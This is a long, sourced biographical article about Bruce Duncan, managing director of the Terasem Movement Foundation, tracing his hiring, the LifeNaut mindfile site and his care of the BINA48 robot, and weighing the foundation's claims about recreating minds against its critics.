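# Bruce Duncan, managing director of the Terasem Movement Foundation

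## From conflict mediation to the Terasem Movement Foundation

Bruce Duncan is an educator and former conflict mediator who runs the Terasem Movement Foundation, a small non-profit in Lincoln, Vermont. The foundation studies whether software could one day recreate a person, or something close enough to talk to, from a record of their memories, beliefs and manner. Duncan has worked on this since about 2005, and for most of that time he has also been the project's spokesman to reporters and conference audiences, usually with a talking robot on the desk beside him. Kavner (2012), in *'You, Robot'*, a report for The Huffington Post, called him the organisation's "most prominent evangelist". Much of what journalists have written about the project came from Duncan.

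### The Rothblatts and Terasem

The idea and most of the money come from Martine and Bina Rothblatt, a married couple. Martine Rothblatt is a lawyer and entrepreneur who started Sirius Satellite Radio and, in 1996, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, which she went on to run as chief executive. *The Terasem Movement, Inc*, a July 2005 blog post that copies Terasem's own web text, also lists her work with the satellite operator PanAmSat and the vehicle-tracking firm Geostar, and her part in drafting a human genome treaty for the United Nations (Abbott, 2005). Bina Rothblatt is a businesswoman and the model for the robot.

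"Terasem" means "earth seed". The Rothblatts took their inspiration from Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels, in which Earthseed is a religion. Terasem Journals' *About Terasem* lists four tenets of the movement, including "Death is Optional" and "God is Technological". The couple built three organisations on these ideas. Terasem Movement, Inc., which dates from 2002 and had its main office in Florida, promoted the extension of human life to the public. The Terasem Movement Foundation followed in 2004 and runs the practical projects, LifeNaut (a free website where people store data about themselves) and the robot BINA48. Terasem Movement Transreligion is a religious body that hosts the movement's journals. The Florida organisation has since dissolved. By April 2019, Live Forever Club's *terasem movement* entry carried a notice that the organisation was joining the foundation under the foundation's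 name.

Duncan manages a research project whose founders also run a religion that more or less assumes the project will succeed. He told Kavner that Martine Rothblatt was "absolutely sure" such records of people would one day exist. His employers are therefore not neutral about the outcome, though that doesn't discredit the work.

The foundation is also very small. Suozzo's *Vermont Nonprofit Navigator* records it as a private operating foundation, which in US tax law is roughly a charity that spends its money on its own programmes rather than on grants to others. ProPublica's *Terasem Movement Foundation Inc* page, which draws on the annual tax returns, shows spending of $129,260 in 2015 and $451,908 in 2024. In every year for which the page names the officers, Duncan is the only one with a salary, and the Rothblatts serve unpaid. His salary was more than a third of the foundation's spending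 in 2015. Ken Picard, in the Vermont weekly Seven Days, described Duncan as the sole employee, so in practice the foundation's work is often Duncan's own.

Sources disagree about where the foundation is based. *Robot blurs biological boundaries* (Addison Independent, 2012) reports that it moved from Bristol to nearby Lincoln in 2011, and the tax records also list Lincoln, but VTDigger (2019) still placed it in Bristol.

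### The two hypotheses

The foundation's stated purpose is to test two claims, the Terasem hypotheses, which both use the invented terms "mindfile" and "mindware". A mindfile is a digital record of one person's memories, beliefs, manner and attitudes, made for software to use later. Terasem calls that software mindware. It would turn a mindfile into a conscious mind, but nobody has built it.

The first hypothesis is that a sufficiently detailed mindfile, combined with mindware, would yield a "conscious analog" of the person. The second is that this analog could go into a new biological or nanotechnological body and have "life experiences comparable to those of a typically birthed human", as quoted in *Building Consciousness in BINA48* (Publika, 2019).

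The second claim depends on the first, and the first depends on mindware, the software that would read the mindfiles. Mindware does not exist, so for now neither claim can be disproved, and the foundation can collect mindfiles for decades without learning whether they contain enough information.

Duncan himself tends to make a much weaker claim than the written hypothesis. In a 2020 podcast interview with Mason, *Robotic Mind Clones w/ Bruce Duncan*, he asked whether it is possible to capture enough about a person's mind and then "re-animate that in a good enough approximation" as an avatar, a chatbot, a hologram or a robot. A chatbot that talked convincingly like someone's late grandfather would satisfy Duncan's version, but it would do little to support the written hypothesis, since convincing talk does not by itself show that the chatbot is conscious. Readers of his interviews have to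 check which of the two claims he is defending.

He also told Mason that the foundation is "actually trying to prove a null hypothesis", namely that the transfer is impossible. This use of the term is slightly odd, because a null hypothesis is the default that researchers try to reject, and they must decide beforehand what result would count against it. Duncan named no such result. The remark does show that he is less committed to an answer than Rothblatt is.

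Outsiders disagreed about the first hypothesis early on. Around 2008 the reporter Mike Ives profiled Duncan for Seven Days and asked two people whose writing the foundation had posted or linked to about the project. (The profile is undated, but it gives Duncan's age as 53, and Kavner gave it as 57 in the summer of 2012.) Keith Wiley, a software engineer at the University of Washington, argued that, leaving out the supernatural, there is no particular reason people couldn't come to understand the brain in enough detail to replicate it. Marshall Brain, who started the website HowStuffWorks, called LifeNaut a fascinating experiment but thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect to recover a person's consciousness from what that person could write down. He pointed out that people forget a great deal and can't judge how what they forgot shaped them.

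Wiley's argument is about copying a brain, though, whereas a mindfile consists of photographs, letters, interview answers and personality-test scores. One can accept Wiley's whole argument and still agree with Brain. Duncan seems to accept the distinction: he told Picard that LifeNaut focuses on the information a brain stores rather than how each part of the brain functions. This makes the project far cheaper than brain mapping, but it doesn't answer Brain's objection.

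The closest thing to a trial so far is BINA48, a talking robot head and shoulders that draws on Bina Rothblatt's mindfile. Hanson Robotics built it in her likeness. Duncan told Mason that the robot is "not a proof of anything" and only illustrates the concept. Because the robot runs on ordinary chatbot software and not on mindware, his description is better than the Addison Independent's, which presented it as an early test of both hypotheses.

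### Education and earlier work

Duncan came to this work from teaching and mediation, with no training in computing. His father was a US Air Force officer, and the family moved around. Duncan told Publika that he spent his formative years in California and Germany and finished school in the 1970s. He said the military-run schools tested new teaching methods, and that he could design his own curriculum in high school. The University of Vermont then let him design his own undergraduate degree. He also took a graduate degree there, and gives education as the field of both.

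Duncan then spent about 25 years as an administrator and conflict mediator for a series of non-profits, according to Ives. Publika gives a more varied list of earlier jobs, including film-making, family counselling and wilderness education. The last employer before Terasem that Ives named was Seeds of Peace, which runs a summer camp for Israeli and Palestinian children. Duncan's speaker biography for Advertising Week describes his role there as "Peace Facilitator". He also taught conflict resolution at the University of Vermont, and Kavner wrote that he was teaching a class on international conflict resolution when he applied to Terasem. Ives's and Kavner's accounts are compatible, since a summer camp leaves the academic year free.

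Publika presented this varied career as ideal preparation for the foundation. People usually find such patterns in hindsight, but this one holds up in one respect. Duncan's main contribution to BINA48 was to interview Bina Rothblatt at length about her life, and his work as a mediator would have given him practice at the kind of listening this required. He told Mason it was like the way a good therapist listens, without judgment or leading questions.

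Duncan himself is the only source for nearly everything in this section. Neither Ives nor Publika quoted a former colleague or employer. The speaker biographies are not independent confirmation, because Advertising Week printed practically the same text as the Canadian conference ideacity's *Bina48+ Bruce Duncan* (2018), including the errors "Principle Investigator" and "As and Educator". Both organisers must have got it from one source, presumably the foundation. The biography published with Mason's podcast puts Duncan's experience in non-profit administration and education at "over 25 years", the same figure Ives gave about twelve years earlier, so that text is probably old as well. It also credits him with producing several independent films and documentaries but gives no titles. The only film named in the speaker biographies, the science fiction feature *2B*, is a Terasem production and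 so belongs to his later career.

There's no particular reason to doubt any of it. A master's degree and some teaching at a state university are ordinary claims that are easy to check.

### The advertisement

Duncan gave the fullest account of his hiring to Publika in October 2019. He came across a local posting for a "digital software consciousness transmission engineer" on the job site Monster.com. He had never heard of such a thing and sent an email out of curiosity, without expecting to get the job. A reply came quickly, with an interview for the following week.

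The address was a storefront that Martine Rothblatt used as an office when she was in Vermont. Duncan had walked past it many times without noticing it. Rothblatt arrived an hour later, and they talked for three hours. She explained her vision and what she meant by transmitting consciousness. Duncan remembered the meeting as less like an interview than a conversation with a favourite science fiction author or philosopher. Two weeks later, Rothblatt emailed to say that he was the least qualified applicant for the post, but the most qualified for another that she and her colleagues hadn't realised they needed. He accepted. He would have to design the job himself, which suited him. "I've designed every job I've ever had," he told Publika.

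The strange job title of engineer for consciousness transmission may have referred in part to running an actual transmitter. Rothblatt had made her name in satellites, and by the time of Ives's profile the foundation was beaming LifeNaut users' mindfiles into space through a commercial satellite link in Burlington. This is a guess, and Duncan has not explained the title that way.

All three accounts of the hiring mention Monster.com. Ives, writing about eleven years before Publika, also described the bookish first meeting, which Duncan compared to "talking to four of my favorite science-fiction writers at once". Kavner wrote that Duncan applied "on a whim", which matches the curiosity in the later version. Neither earlier account mentions the email about being the least qualified. Short newspaper pieces leave things out, so the omission proves little, but lines like this also tend to improve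 with retelling. Rothblatt could confirm the email, but she declined to speak to either Ives or Kavner, so Duncan is the only witness in all three versions.

Accounts conflict on how Duncan became managing director. Kavner wrote that he "quickly rose through the ranks", whereas Publika wrote that Rothblatt created the role for him. Publika's account seems likelier because the foundation has never had many ranks. Around 2008, Ives met one colleague, Nick Mayer, and heard of a web team. Duncan was already managing director by then, but it is less certain whether he had the title from his first day. The earliest tax return for which ProPublica names the officers is for 2015, and it misspells his name as "Bruce Buncan".

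### 2004 or 2005

Duncan has been managing director since 2004, according to the biography that FUTURES Podcast (2020) published with Mason's interview. His own remarks mostly point to 2005. In June 2012 he spoke to Kavner of "the past seven years I've been working on this project", and in October 2019 he told Publika that he had been hired 14 years earlier. In the podcast he said he had known the Rothblatts for "15 plus years", which would fit either date.

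The foundation dates to 2004, according to web text that Abbott copied the following summer, and the most likely explanation is that the biography's writer used the foundation's starting year as Duncan's. Tax records also suggest that he started after 2004. Suozzo dated the foundation's tax exemption to November 2005, and the earliest return ProPublica lists is for 2005. The foundation could have hired him before its paperwork was done, but only the biography supports 2004. Duncan told Publika that the LifeNaut site existed within his first six months, but sources differ on when it launched. Picard put the launch in 2006, and Ives's profile implies 2007 or 2008. Only Picard's date fits easily with a 2005 start.

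## Building LifeNaut and recording Bina Rothblatt, 2005 to 2010

LifeNaut probably opened to the public in the summer of 2007. In *A Bristol Nonprofit Wants to Replicate Your Brain* (Seven Days, 2008), a profile of Duncan dated 18 July 2008 in the archive listing, Ives wrote that the site had launched the summer before. The earlier dates may refer to when it was being built. The foundation's 2020 tax return, reproduced on the data site Civic Intelligence, still lists an item from August 2006 that cost $40,489 and had a five-year life, the usual tax category for computers. So Duncan and his colleagues may have had a working archive in 2006 and opened it to everyone a year later, but this is a guess.

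### From photograph to avatar

New Scientist's *Immortal avatars* (2010) gives the best description of the site in use. Its reporter built an avatar of herself, starting with a front-on, expressionless photograph of her face, which LifeNaut's software animated so that it could speak, wink and blink. She then took a personality test, rating how well each of some 480 statements, such as "I sympathise with the homeless", described her. The site then prompted her for diary entries, photographs and video, tagged with dates, places and keywords, to give the avatar something like memories. She also spent hours chatting with other LifeNaut avatars so that hers would learn how she greeted people and what she liked.

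The avatar's conversation came from Jabberwacky, a chatbot that Rollo Carpenter of the British company Icogno had developed through exchanges with millions of people since 1997. It had no set script. It looked for patterns across all those conversations to choose a reply that fit what someone had just typed, so most of the material for an avatar's small talk came from strangers.

The reporter asked her husband to judge the avatar. He found its answers on politics, food and sport to be nonsense, and it got her age wrong and said it was depressed. This was only one person's judgment of a short chat, but Carpenter himself thought an avatar would probably need a lifetime of conversations with its owner to become truly like them.

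Terasem's Florida organisation funded CyBeRev, a much more demanding project with thousands of questions by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. Lori Rhodes, who worked there, told New Scientist that answering them all would take five years at an hour a day. LifeNaut had 480 statements, which a user could finish in an evening.

Duncan had a mindfile too, and in 2008 he showed it to Ives, who was reporting for *Seven Days*. He had scored 47 per cent on "reflection" and 21 per cent on "nurturance". An avatar called MIA greeted visitors on the home page, and Duncan admitted that it was still laughably unlike a human. Kathryn Flagg reported in the *Addison Independent*'s "Nonprofit seeks immortality through technology" that by early 2010 he and his colleague Nick Mayer were also trying out headsets that monitor brain waves.

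Flagg also wrote that the two men were collecting data for mindware they expected other people to write. The sceptical Weird Things blog post *get ready for the singularity with a mind file* (2010) quoted LifeNaut's FAQ as suggesting that this might take 20 or 30 years.

### Privacy, death and DNA

LifeNaut invited users to upload medical information along with everything else, and at first all of it was public. Duncan told Ives that he and his web team had made this choice early on. When Flagg raised privacy about two years later, Duncan answered that nobody should put anything online, on LifeNaut or on Facebook, that they didn't want the world to know. This advice is sensible for a social network but unsuitable for a mindfile, because people who followed it would leave out much of what makes them who they are. The foundation later stopped requiring mindfiles to be public. By the time Picard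 wrote about it in Seven Days, around 2015, users could keep a mindfile private, show it to chosen friends and family, or publish it.

They could also send it into space. In 2008 the foundation's "spacecast" went from Burlington to a satellite 22,300 miles above the equator, and the signal continued outwards. Picard described the later version as an optional service that used radio telescopes. Duncan presented it as insurance, saying that if an asteroid destroyed the Earth, "your information will still be out there". But the signals are weak and spread out as they travel, so someone far away would need a very good receiver to use them.

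Under LifeNaut's 2008 terms of use, which users accepted by signing up for the free site, a mindfile did not expire when its owner died. Users who submitted medical or genetic records also authorised the site's administrators to create a "conscious analog" of them once LifeNaut had a "reasonable belief that you are deemed legally dead". The administrators would decide for themselves whether that condition was met. The clause had no practical effect because nobody could make such an analog.

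In 2010 the foundation added DNA storage, which it called a "biofile". The idea was that a mindfile would need a body, and that stored cells might one day help to supply one. Flagg gave the planned price as $1 a day. According to Picard, the foundation eventually charged a single $99 fee for a kit with which users collected cells from inside their cheeks and posted them back. Duncan told Middlebury College's student newspaper, The Middlebury Campus, in *Bina48* that he processed the samples himself in the basement of the Lincoln office. The cells went into liquid nitrogen.

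In February 2012 the Addison Independent reported about 20 samples, or roughly one for every thousand LifeNaut users. Duncan has said repeatedly that the foundation does not clone people. He told the paper that the foundation offered cheap storage in case society one day considered cloning legal and ethical.

### How many people used it

LifeNaut had about 7,000 registered users in July 2008, more than 20,000 by February 2012, and about 30,000 in 2013. In October 2015, The Middlebury Campus reported over 47,000, which seems to be the latest published count. Users signed up about twice as fast after early 2012 as before, possibly because the robot was becoming more famous.

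Only about 200 of LifeNaut's 7,000 users in 2008, under 3 per cent, had made an avatar from their mindfile. The Addison Independent wrote in 2012 that more than 20,000 users had mindfiles that expressed themselves through avatars. The paper almost certainly confused accounts with avatars, unless a much larger share of users had made avatars by then.

Not every account represents a person who recorded themselves. Duncan told the Middlebury paper that groups of users had built mindfiles about other people, including Abraham Lincoln. Reporters who tried the site for an article presumably count as users too. The useful number for the experiment would be how many people had recorded enough about themselves for software to work with. The foundation would have to decide how much is enough before it could count them, and it doesn't seem to have published a figure.

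### Rothblatt's money and Duncan's job

Martine Rothblatt presided over the foundation's board, and Duncan ran the foundation day to day. According to Ives, another of the Rothblatts' charities, the World Against Racism Foundation, gave Terasem $1.6 million in 2007, including $64,243 for computer equipment and $236,937 for an "educational film". Flagg found in the tax records for 2008 that the Rothblatts personally gave a further $515,000.

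This was a lot of money for a foundation that spent $280,211 in 2010 and $165,562 in 2011. ProPublica's figures show no contributions from 2011 to 2015, when the foundation relied on its savings and investments. It then received about $1 million in 2016 and another $952,000 in 2021. Picard's phrase "amply self-funded" is fair if it refers to Rothblatt's wealth, but the foundation's annual budget was small.

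The Rothblatts kept formal control throughout. Martine was still president in the 2015 return, and from 2016 Bina was president and Martine treasurer. Intellispect's summary of the 2023 return lists Duncan at 40 hours a week and each Rothblatt on the board at half an hour. These hours suggest that Duncan had plenty of freedom in practice, though they may have been different in 2006, when the project was new. The same return lists $156,000 in wages for non-officer staff, so Duncan, the only employee when Picard met him, had paid colleagues by then.

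### The film and the museum

Ives reported in 2008 that the foundation had commissioned a feature film with the working title *Transbeman*, Rothblatt's word for a transitional bio-electronic human. The film came out as *2B*. Terasem Media & Films' *2B Press Kit 2023* (2023) once gives the title as "2B (Transbeman)", and the finished film includes Mia 2.0, a character Ives described as a woman made from a mindfile. In the story, Mia and her inventor stage a crime to prove that people no longer need bodies of flesh. Richard Kroehling directed the film in New York in 21 days, and it was first shown at the Woodstock Film Festival in October 2009.

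The film's press kit credits Rothblatt as executive producer and Eric Nadler and Bob Coen as producers, and lists Duncan only as the person to contact. Advertising Week's biography calls Duncan managing producer of Terasem's film company. Kevin Murakami, an instructor at Champlain College in Burlington, wrote that Duncan "made" the film, which overstates Duncan's role.

Duncan told Ives that *Transbeman* was not an advocacy film and that he and Rothblatt had supplied a plot without censoring the film-maker. Kroehling's statement in the press kit, which dwells on his own doubts and anxieties, is consistent with this. But the story idea was Rothblatt's, and the World Against Racism Foundation said the film was about the "perils of fleshism", meaning prejudice in favour of biological bodies. The film could therefore argue its funder's case even if Kroehling had a free hand.

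The comparison with racism was deliberate, and it also explains why a foundation for mind uploading has an online World Against Racism Museum, which Duncan manages. He told the Middlebury paper that Martine and Bina are a biracial couple who feel strongly about promoting "joyful diversity".

### Interviewing Bina Rothblatt

Duncan himself interviewed Bina Rothblatt for the robot's mindfile, whereas most LifeNaut users had to record themselves. Hanson Robotics joined the project in 2009, he told Publika, and he then spent several weeks with the company fitting the material to its software.

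The interview transcripts went into a database, where each passage carried a probability rating for its relevance to a given topic. Duncan told The Middlebury Campus that a story Bina had told about growing up, for example, would rate highly for "childhood", so a question about childhood would tend to bring it up. The method finds things she once said, but it can't predict what she would say about something Duncan never asked.

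The length of the interviews therefore matters, but published figures differ. The Middlebury paper put it at almost 80 hours, while other accounts give over 20 hours or over 100. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 20 hours is about 180,000 words, the length of two novels, and 100 hours is about ten novels. Perhaps the low figure covers a first round and the high one includes later sessions or other work on the mindfile, but no account gives this explanation. Even the highest figure is a small fraction of the 1,800 hours that CyBeRev asked of its users.

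Leland (2016) gave a different account in the radio programme *Wish You Were Here*, saying that Bina typed her memories, likes and dislikes into a computer over several days. Duncan's version is more likely, because he did the work and Murakami also described transcripts of video interviews. Bina may have typed some of the material as well.

### A test without a result

The foundation calls this work the Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment. Martine Rothblatt set out the design in a 2012 paper of that name. Expert psychologists would assess a person from recordings of that person's interactions, and psychologists would also interview and assess software that drew on the same recordings. If the two assessments showed the software to be comparable to the person, that would support the first Terasem hypothesis.

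This is a better test than asking a husband, but psychologists can judge only whether two sets of answers show the same temperament, beliefs and way of talking. They have no accepted method for telling whether the software is conscious, so a very good imitation would pass. A failure wouldn't settle much either, since the foundation could blame a thin mindfile or immature software. Duncan told Publika that the experiment would run for "as long as it takes."

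No result seems to have been published. In 2025 Terasem Movement Transreligion's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* carried Ruben Novoa's article "Mindfile and Mindware: Where are we on the path?", an unlikely title if a trial had already succeeded. The Spanish researcher Raúl Arrabales planned a smaller test for July 2010, which may not have happened. He intended to rate a LifeNaut avatar on Conscale, his scale of machine consciousness, and told New Scientist that he expected a score of about 3 out of 10, roughly that of an earthworm.

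The foundation's tax returns also don't make LifeNaut sound much like an experiment, which is hard to reconcile with Duncan's talk of trying to prove a null hypothesis. The 2023 return lists LifeNaut under research but gives its purpose as "demonstrating the practicality and importance of achieving diversity, unity, and joyful immortality".

### Brain, Young and the Wright brothers

Marshall Brain had objected that people can't write down influences they have forgotten, and Ives printed no reply from Duncan. Duncan came closest to answering years later, when he told Picard about other ways to gather data, such as video motion capture, psychological tests and the books, films and music a person takes in. These methods help somewhat, because someone who has forgotten a childhood fright may still flinch at dogs, and a camera can record the flinch even if no one knows about the fright. But capturing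 such reactions would take years of recording in all sorts of situations, and LifeNaut mostly holds what users chose to upload.

Even automatic recording may not be enough. Nigel Shadbolt's team at the University of Southampton was combining photographs taken through the day with diaries, location data and browsing records. Shadbolt told New Scientist that he could surely give such software an attitude, but he very much doubted it would be his own.

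Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at Berkeley, rejected the whole approach. According to a summary on the blog Technoccult, he thought more data would not help because an avatar is not a person in any meaningful sense. His objection counts against the written hypothesis but not against Duncan's weaker version of it.

Elaine Young, who taught e-business and marketing at Champlain College, tried out LifeNaut at Seven Days' request. She liked it as a record of people's lives and called it "social networking on steroids", but she had religious and ethical doubts. She was a practising Catholic who did not believe that Duncan or anyone else could duplicate a soul, and she expected the idea of replicating brains to leave people "more than mildly creeped out".

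Duncan granted that religious people might have reservations and talked about his grandfather instead. He had only some of his grandfather's letters from the First World War and a few scratchy recordings. Duncan said that with a fuller mindfile, he could be talking with his grandfather today. The example is appealing, but it doesn't answer Young, who didn't object to better records of the dead but to treating the record as the person.

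When Ives asked about ethics, Duncan said he had not considered it in any depth. He said that would be like asking the Wright brothers whether they had considered the ethics of flight before their first successful take-off. The comparison works only if all the ethical questions come after success. But an aeroplane has no interests, whereas the first successful "conscious analog" would be a mind made without knowing whether it would suffer. The foundation had also already answered one ethical question in its terms of use, where it gave itself permission to recreate users after death.

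In Duncan's defence, nothing on LifeNaut in 2008 was close to take-off, and he said he looked forward to discussing ethics as questions came up. By October 2013 he wanted that discussion sooner, while the technology was still in development. Champlain College's *The World's Most Advanced Humanoid Robot* (2013) quotes him telling an audience, "We need to have these discussions now."

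## Looking after BINA48, 2010 to 2026

Martine Rothblatt commissioned BINA48 from the roboticist David Hanson, who had introduced himself after hearing her speak at a conference in Chicago. Hanson recalled on the American radio programme Radiolab (2011) that she wanted a portrait of her wife that captured her personality and memories as well as her looks. Kavner gave the price as $125,000. Megan James, who interviewed the robot for Seven Days in 2013, gave it as $127,000 and dated the commission to 2007. Hanson's company, then in Plano, Texas, took about three years to build the robot, and Duncan has looked after it since it was finished in 2010.

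### A head on a desk

BINA48 has no body below the shoulders. Hanson used laser scanners to make a mould of Bina's face, wrinkles and scars included, and cast it in Frubber, his own soft, rubbery material. According to the Addison Independent, 32 motors under this skin produce 64 expressions, some of which Kavner thought grotesque. The eyes contain cameras linked to face-recognition software, and a microphone picks up speech, but the robot can't feel touch or temperature. Duncan told Publika that this might matter, because roboticists may find that a mind without a full set of bodily senses never reflects what it is like to live in the physical world. That would be a serious problem for the first Terasem hypothesis, which doesn't require a body.

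Duncan says the 48 in the name stands for a target of 48 exaflops of processing speed (48 billion billion calculations a second) and 48 exabytes of memory, which he believes would exceed a human mind. James wrote that the robot ran far below that. The journalist Jon Ronson, who visited in the autumn of 2010, gave a simpler explanation in GQ's *Robots Say the Damnedest Things* (2011): Bina was 48 when the work began.

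Ronson found the robot in the attic room of a clapboard house. By 2015 the foundation had moved to Lincoln, where its office was a converted two-car garage that Leland called "stifling". In 2012 Kavner still placed the office in Bristol, but he described it as just west of the Lincoln Gap, which fits Lincoln better.

### Lunch, voice training and a suitcase

Duncan told Ronson that he had lunch with the robot or talked to it every day, and that the foundation considered it one of the staff. The website Technology and Society wrote that he had arguably spent more time with it than anyone else. By Duncan's count, Bina Rothblatt had talked to it only seven or eight times in about ten years.

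Much of Duncan's job was preparing people to talk to the robot. It relied on Dragon, a $99 dictation program that had to be trained on each new voice, so Ronson first had to read a set text aloud. He chose John F. Kennedy's inaugural address over a humour column. Duncan advised James to enunciate like a newscaster and to cut off any rambling answer with "Excuse me", and told her she could type her questions if speaking didn't work. He also asked Ronson not to swear in front of the robot, because it remembered every encounter. Duncan packed the robot in a suitcase for trips. Audiences sometimes gasped when he did this on stage, and someone once said it looked as if he were putting the robot in a casket.

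Duncan told Kavner that the more people spoke to the robot, the more it learned. According to James, each successful exchange was supposed to reinforce the software's decisions about what to say. But Duncan also told her that nobody had added much to the robot's character information since its creation. Two years later he told The Middlebury Campus that a machine able to reflect on information and draw new conclusions was still "the Holy Grail in artificial intelligence".

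Duncan said he had probably learned how to talk to the robot, much as one falls into a rhythm with someone from another country. Andrew Stein, a reporter for the Addison Independent, did the same in an afternoon. In *Robot is conversant on many topics*, Stein explained that questions about what the robot thought tended to produce the stock reply "Too much thinking makes me sleepy," so he stopped asking "Do you think you're human?" and asked "Are you human?" Duncan reported a great deal of progress in early 2012, but part of it may have been his own improvement at talking to the robot. Having people who had never met the robot ask it the same questions each year would have separated its progress from his, but nobody seems to have done this.

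### How it produced an answer

In the early 2010s, Dragon turned the visitor's speech into text, and the robot's own software looked for possible replies in the mindfile, in a chatbot that handled small talk, and on the internet, which supplied facts. The software scored each one for how well it suited the conversation, and a synthetic voice read out the one with the highest score. James could see the scores before each reply on a screen that Duncan had beside the robot.

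Ronson happened to test Duncan's example, a childhood memory, when he asked the robot what its childhood in California had been like. In an illustration with invented numbers, a passage from Bina's interviews about her family might score 0.8, an encyclopedia entry on California 0.4, and a chatbot line about the weather 0.1, so the robot would choose the family passage. Ronson did get such a passage, in which Bina had become "the mother of everyone else in the family".

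The method fails when the software misjudges the topic. In James's interview the robot offered to share some gossip, and she began to ask about Angelina Jolie and someone else. The robot cut in with "Angelina Jolie, born June 4, 1975." The name had apparently led the software to an encyclopedia, and it scored a date of birth higher than anything resembling gossip. The method also fails when the stored text is wrong. Ronson asked whether the robot had a soul and heard, among other things, "Doesn't everyone has a solar?" That looks very much like "Doesn't everyone have a soul?" garbled by a dictation program. If so, the error was in the database and could recur when someone else asked.

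Duncan told the Addison Independent that a human had written everything the robot could say, but "what she chooses to say has not been decided ahead of time". This is accurate, and it explains why the robot seldom gave the same answer twice. It is also true of a search engine, whose programmers don't decide in advance which page will come first. The Addison Independent understood Duncan to mean that the robot could make autonomous decisions, which is a stronger claim than the mechanism supports.

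BINA48 told Stein that it was a person and that it wanted people to accept its rights. James, who heard similar lines, wrote that the robot recognised these rights as its own. But if people wrote all the robot's lines, they also wrote its demands for rights, and the software only had to find them. Duncan thought the material on robot rights probably came from conversations between Bina and Martine.

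Not all the lines came from Bina, either. The robot gave its favourite book as Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a favourite of computer programmers, and Ronson suspected that someone at Hanson Robotics had slipped it in. Duncan replied that the robot had more than one "parent". Bina was its "higher key", he said, but Hanson's staff had influenced it too. In 2019 he put Bina's share at about 85 per cent, but didn't say how he had arrived at this. It is unclear what one would count. Lines in the database and lines spoken would give different answers, since the chatbot handled most greetings.

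### What reporters heard

When Ronson first greeted BINA48, it replied with a remark about the difficulty of moving society forward. Duncan blamed Ronson's English accent, turned the robot off, adjusted something on its hard drive and started again. It improved, but Ronson found the next three hours "quite random and disappointing". On Radiolab, he called this part of the conversation "total emptiness". When he said the robot sounded psychotic, Duncan told him to think of it as a three-year-old.

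Late in the day Ronson asked the robot about growing up, and it told him at length about a brother who had come home from Vietnam and eventually fallen apart. Ronson was moved and compared the moment to a Renaissance portrait in which the real person suddenly appears, though he was clear that the robot was not conscious. The robot then began repeating itself. Kavner had a similar experience two years later, when the robot brought up an old family quarrel involving one of the Rothblatts' sons. He concluded that the passage came, perhaps word for word, from an interview with Bina.

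These were the robot's best moments, and in both it was more or less playing back something Bina had said. They are good evidence that her interviews were vivid and that the software could sometimes find the right passage. They also show that one person's mindfile contains details of other people's troubles, which the robot repeated to visiting journalists.

BINA48's shorter exchanges ranged from witty to useless. When James asked whether it had a happy memory, it replied, "Do I need one?" Kavner asked for the farthest planet from the earth and got "That which is the farthest planet from the earth." Printed interviews probably make the robot seem better at conversation than it was. Stein called his own transcript a highlight reel and admitted he had sometimes asked a question six or seven times before getting a suitable answer. On his first visit the face-recognition software wasn't working,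 and he had to come back a few days later.

Hanson told Radiolab that the system was a delicate balance of many pieces of software and would break without constant tuning, but he promised a much more stable version within two weeks. Stein's repeated questions came about seven months after that broadcast.

Duncan later spoke more frankly about the early years. In 2019 he told Publika that the robot of 2010 was a "pretty chaotic mishmash" that didn't know how human conversation worked and would go "on and on and on". He had once asked a psychologist friend to talk to it, and she told him she had worked with people like this and that they were called schizophrenics. He now compared the robot of that time to a two-year-old with a large vocabulary, whereas he had compared it to a three-year-old when he spoke to Ronson.

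### New software, new teachers

Duncan also told Publika that the robot had reached "another level" in the previous two years, which dates the change to about 2017 or 2018. The foundation had added a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to the older software. Duncan said he had since heard new things from the robot, and that it had become more of a reflection of Bina. Better searching could explain this without any new thinking, because the software might now select passages that had always scored too low to be chosen. The Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat met the robot in July 2019, after the change, and reported in its headline that BINA48 had completed university courses but stumbled in simple conversation.

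Stephanie Dinkins, an artist and professor at Stony Brook University in New York, had been recording conversations with BINA48 since 2014, partly to explore how a world run by algorithms would affect minority groups. The robot looks like a Black woman because Bina Rothblatt is one. When Dinkins asked how the robot represented Black women in America, the foundation asked Bina to come back for more interviews, Duncan told Mason. She talked about growing up African American in California and the racism she had faced, and the foundation added this to the mindfile.

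Duncan told the story as an example of Bina's continuing support. It also shows how a mindfile can miss something large. After dozens of hours of original interviews, the foundation still felt it needed more on a subject that had affected Bina's whole life. An outsider noticed the gap while Bina was alive and willing to answer questions about it, but someone who hopes to come back from a mindfile after death won't be able to fill gaps found after they die.

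In 2017 BINA48 joined a course on the philosophy of love taught by William Barry at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. Duncan told Mason that the robot had also taken part in a class on the ethics of technology. In 2018 Barry used it as a co-teacher for a class at West Point, the US Army's academy. BINA48 was promoted as the first robot to go to college, but Peter Sillen, a film-maker who followed the course, said in Filmmaker Magazine's *This Isn’t Just Any AI* that Bina had probably once said she would like to go to college, and that the robot was mimicking what her conversation there might have been. He thought Duncan saw the class as an opportunity to start discussions about who is missing from science and technology.

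The poet Sasha Stiles ran what Duncan called a poetry mentoring project, and based a 2020 exhibition on conversations with the robot. Duncan told Mason that Stiles was influencing its understanding of literature. He compared this to his own children coming home from preschool with ideas their parents hadn't given them. Asked whether the aim was still to match the real Bina, he said an exact copy wasn't the foundation's only goal and probably wasn't practical.

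That is reasonable for a public exhibit, but it makes the robot less useful to the experiment. Psychologists who ran the Terasem test on BINA48 after 2020 would also have been assessing whatever Barry and Stiles had added. The foundation could avoid this by keeping a separate copy that used only Bina's own words, but Duncan hasn't mentioned one.

### ChatGPT and *Love Machina*

By 2020 the foundation was focusing less on collecting data and more on mindware. Duncan told Mason that it wanted a universal application that could animate anybody's mindfile. OpenAI built something like the conversational part of that application first. Its chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, runs on a large language model, a program that composes new sentences by predicting which words are likely to come next. In the summer of 2023 Sillen filmed the foundation connecting BINA48 to ChatGPT.

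Sillen's interviewer at Filmmaker Magazine called the film's before-and-after comparison "just astonishing". Sillen saw it as the arrival of mindware. In Science & Film's *BINA48 Meets ChatGPT in LOVE MACHINA*, he said Martine's idea had seemed about 20 years away, "And then all of a sudden, boom, it's here". His claim is fair for Duncan's weaker version of the project, but not for the conscious mind promised in the written hypothesis.

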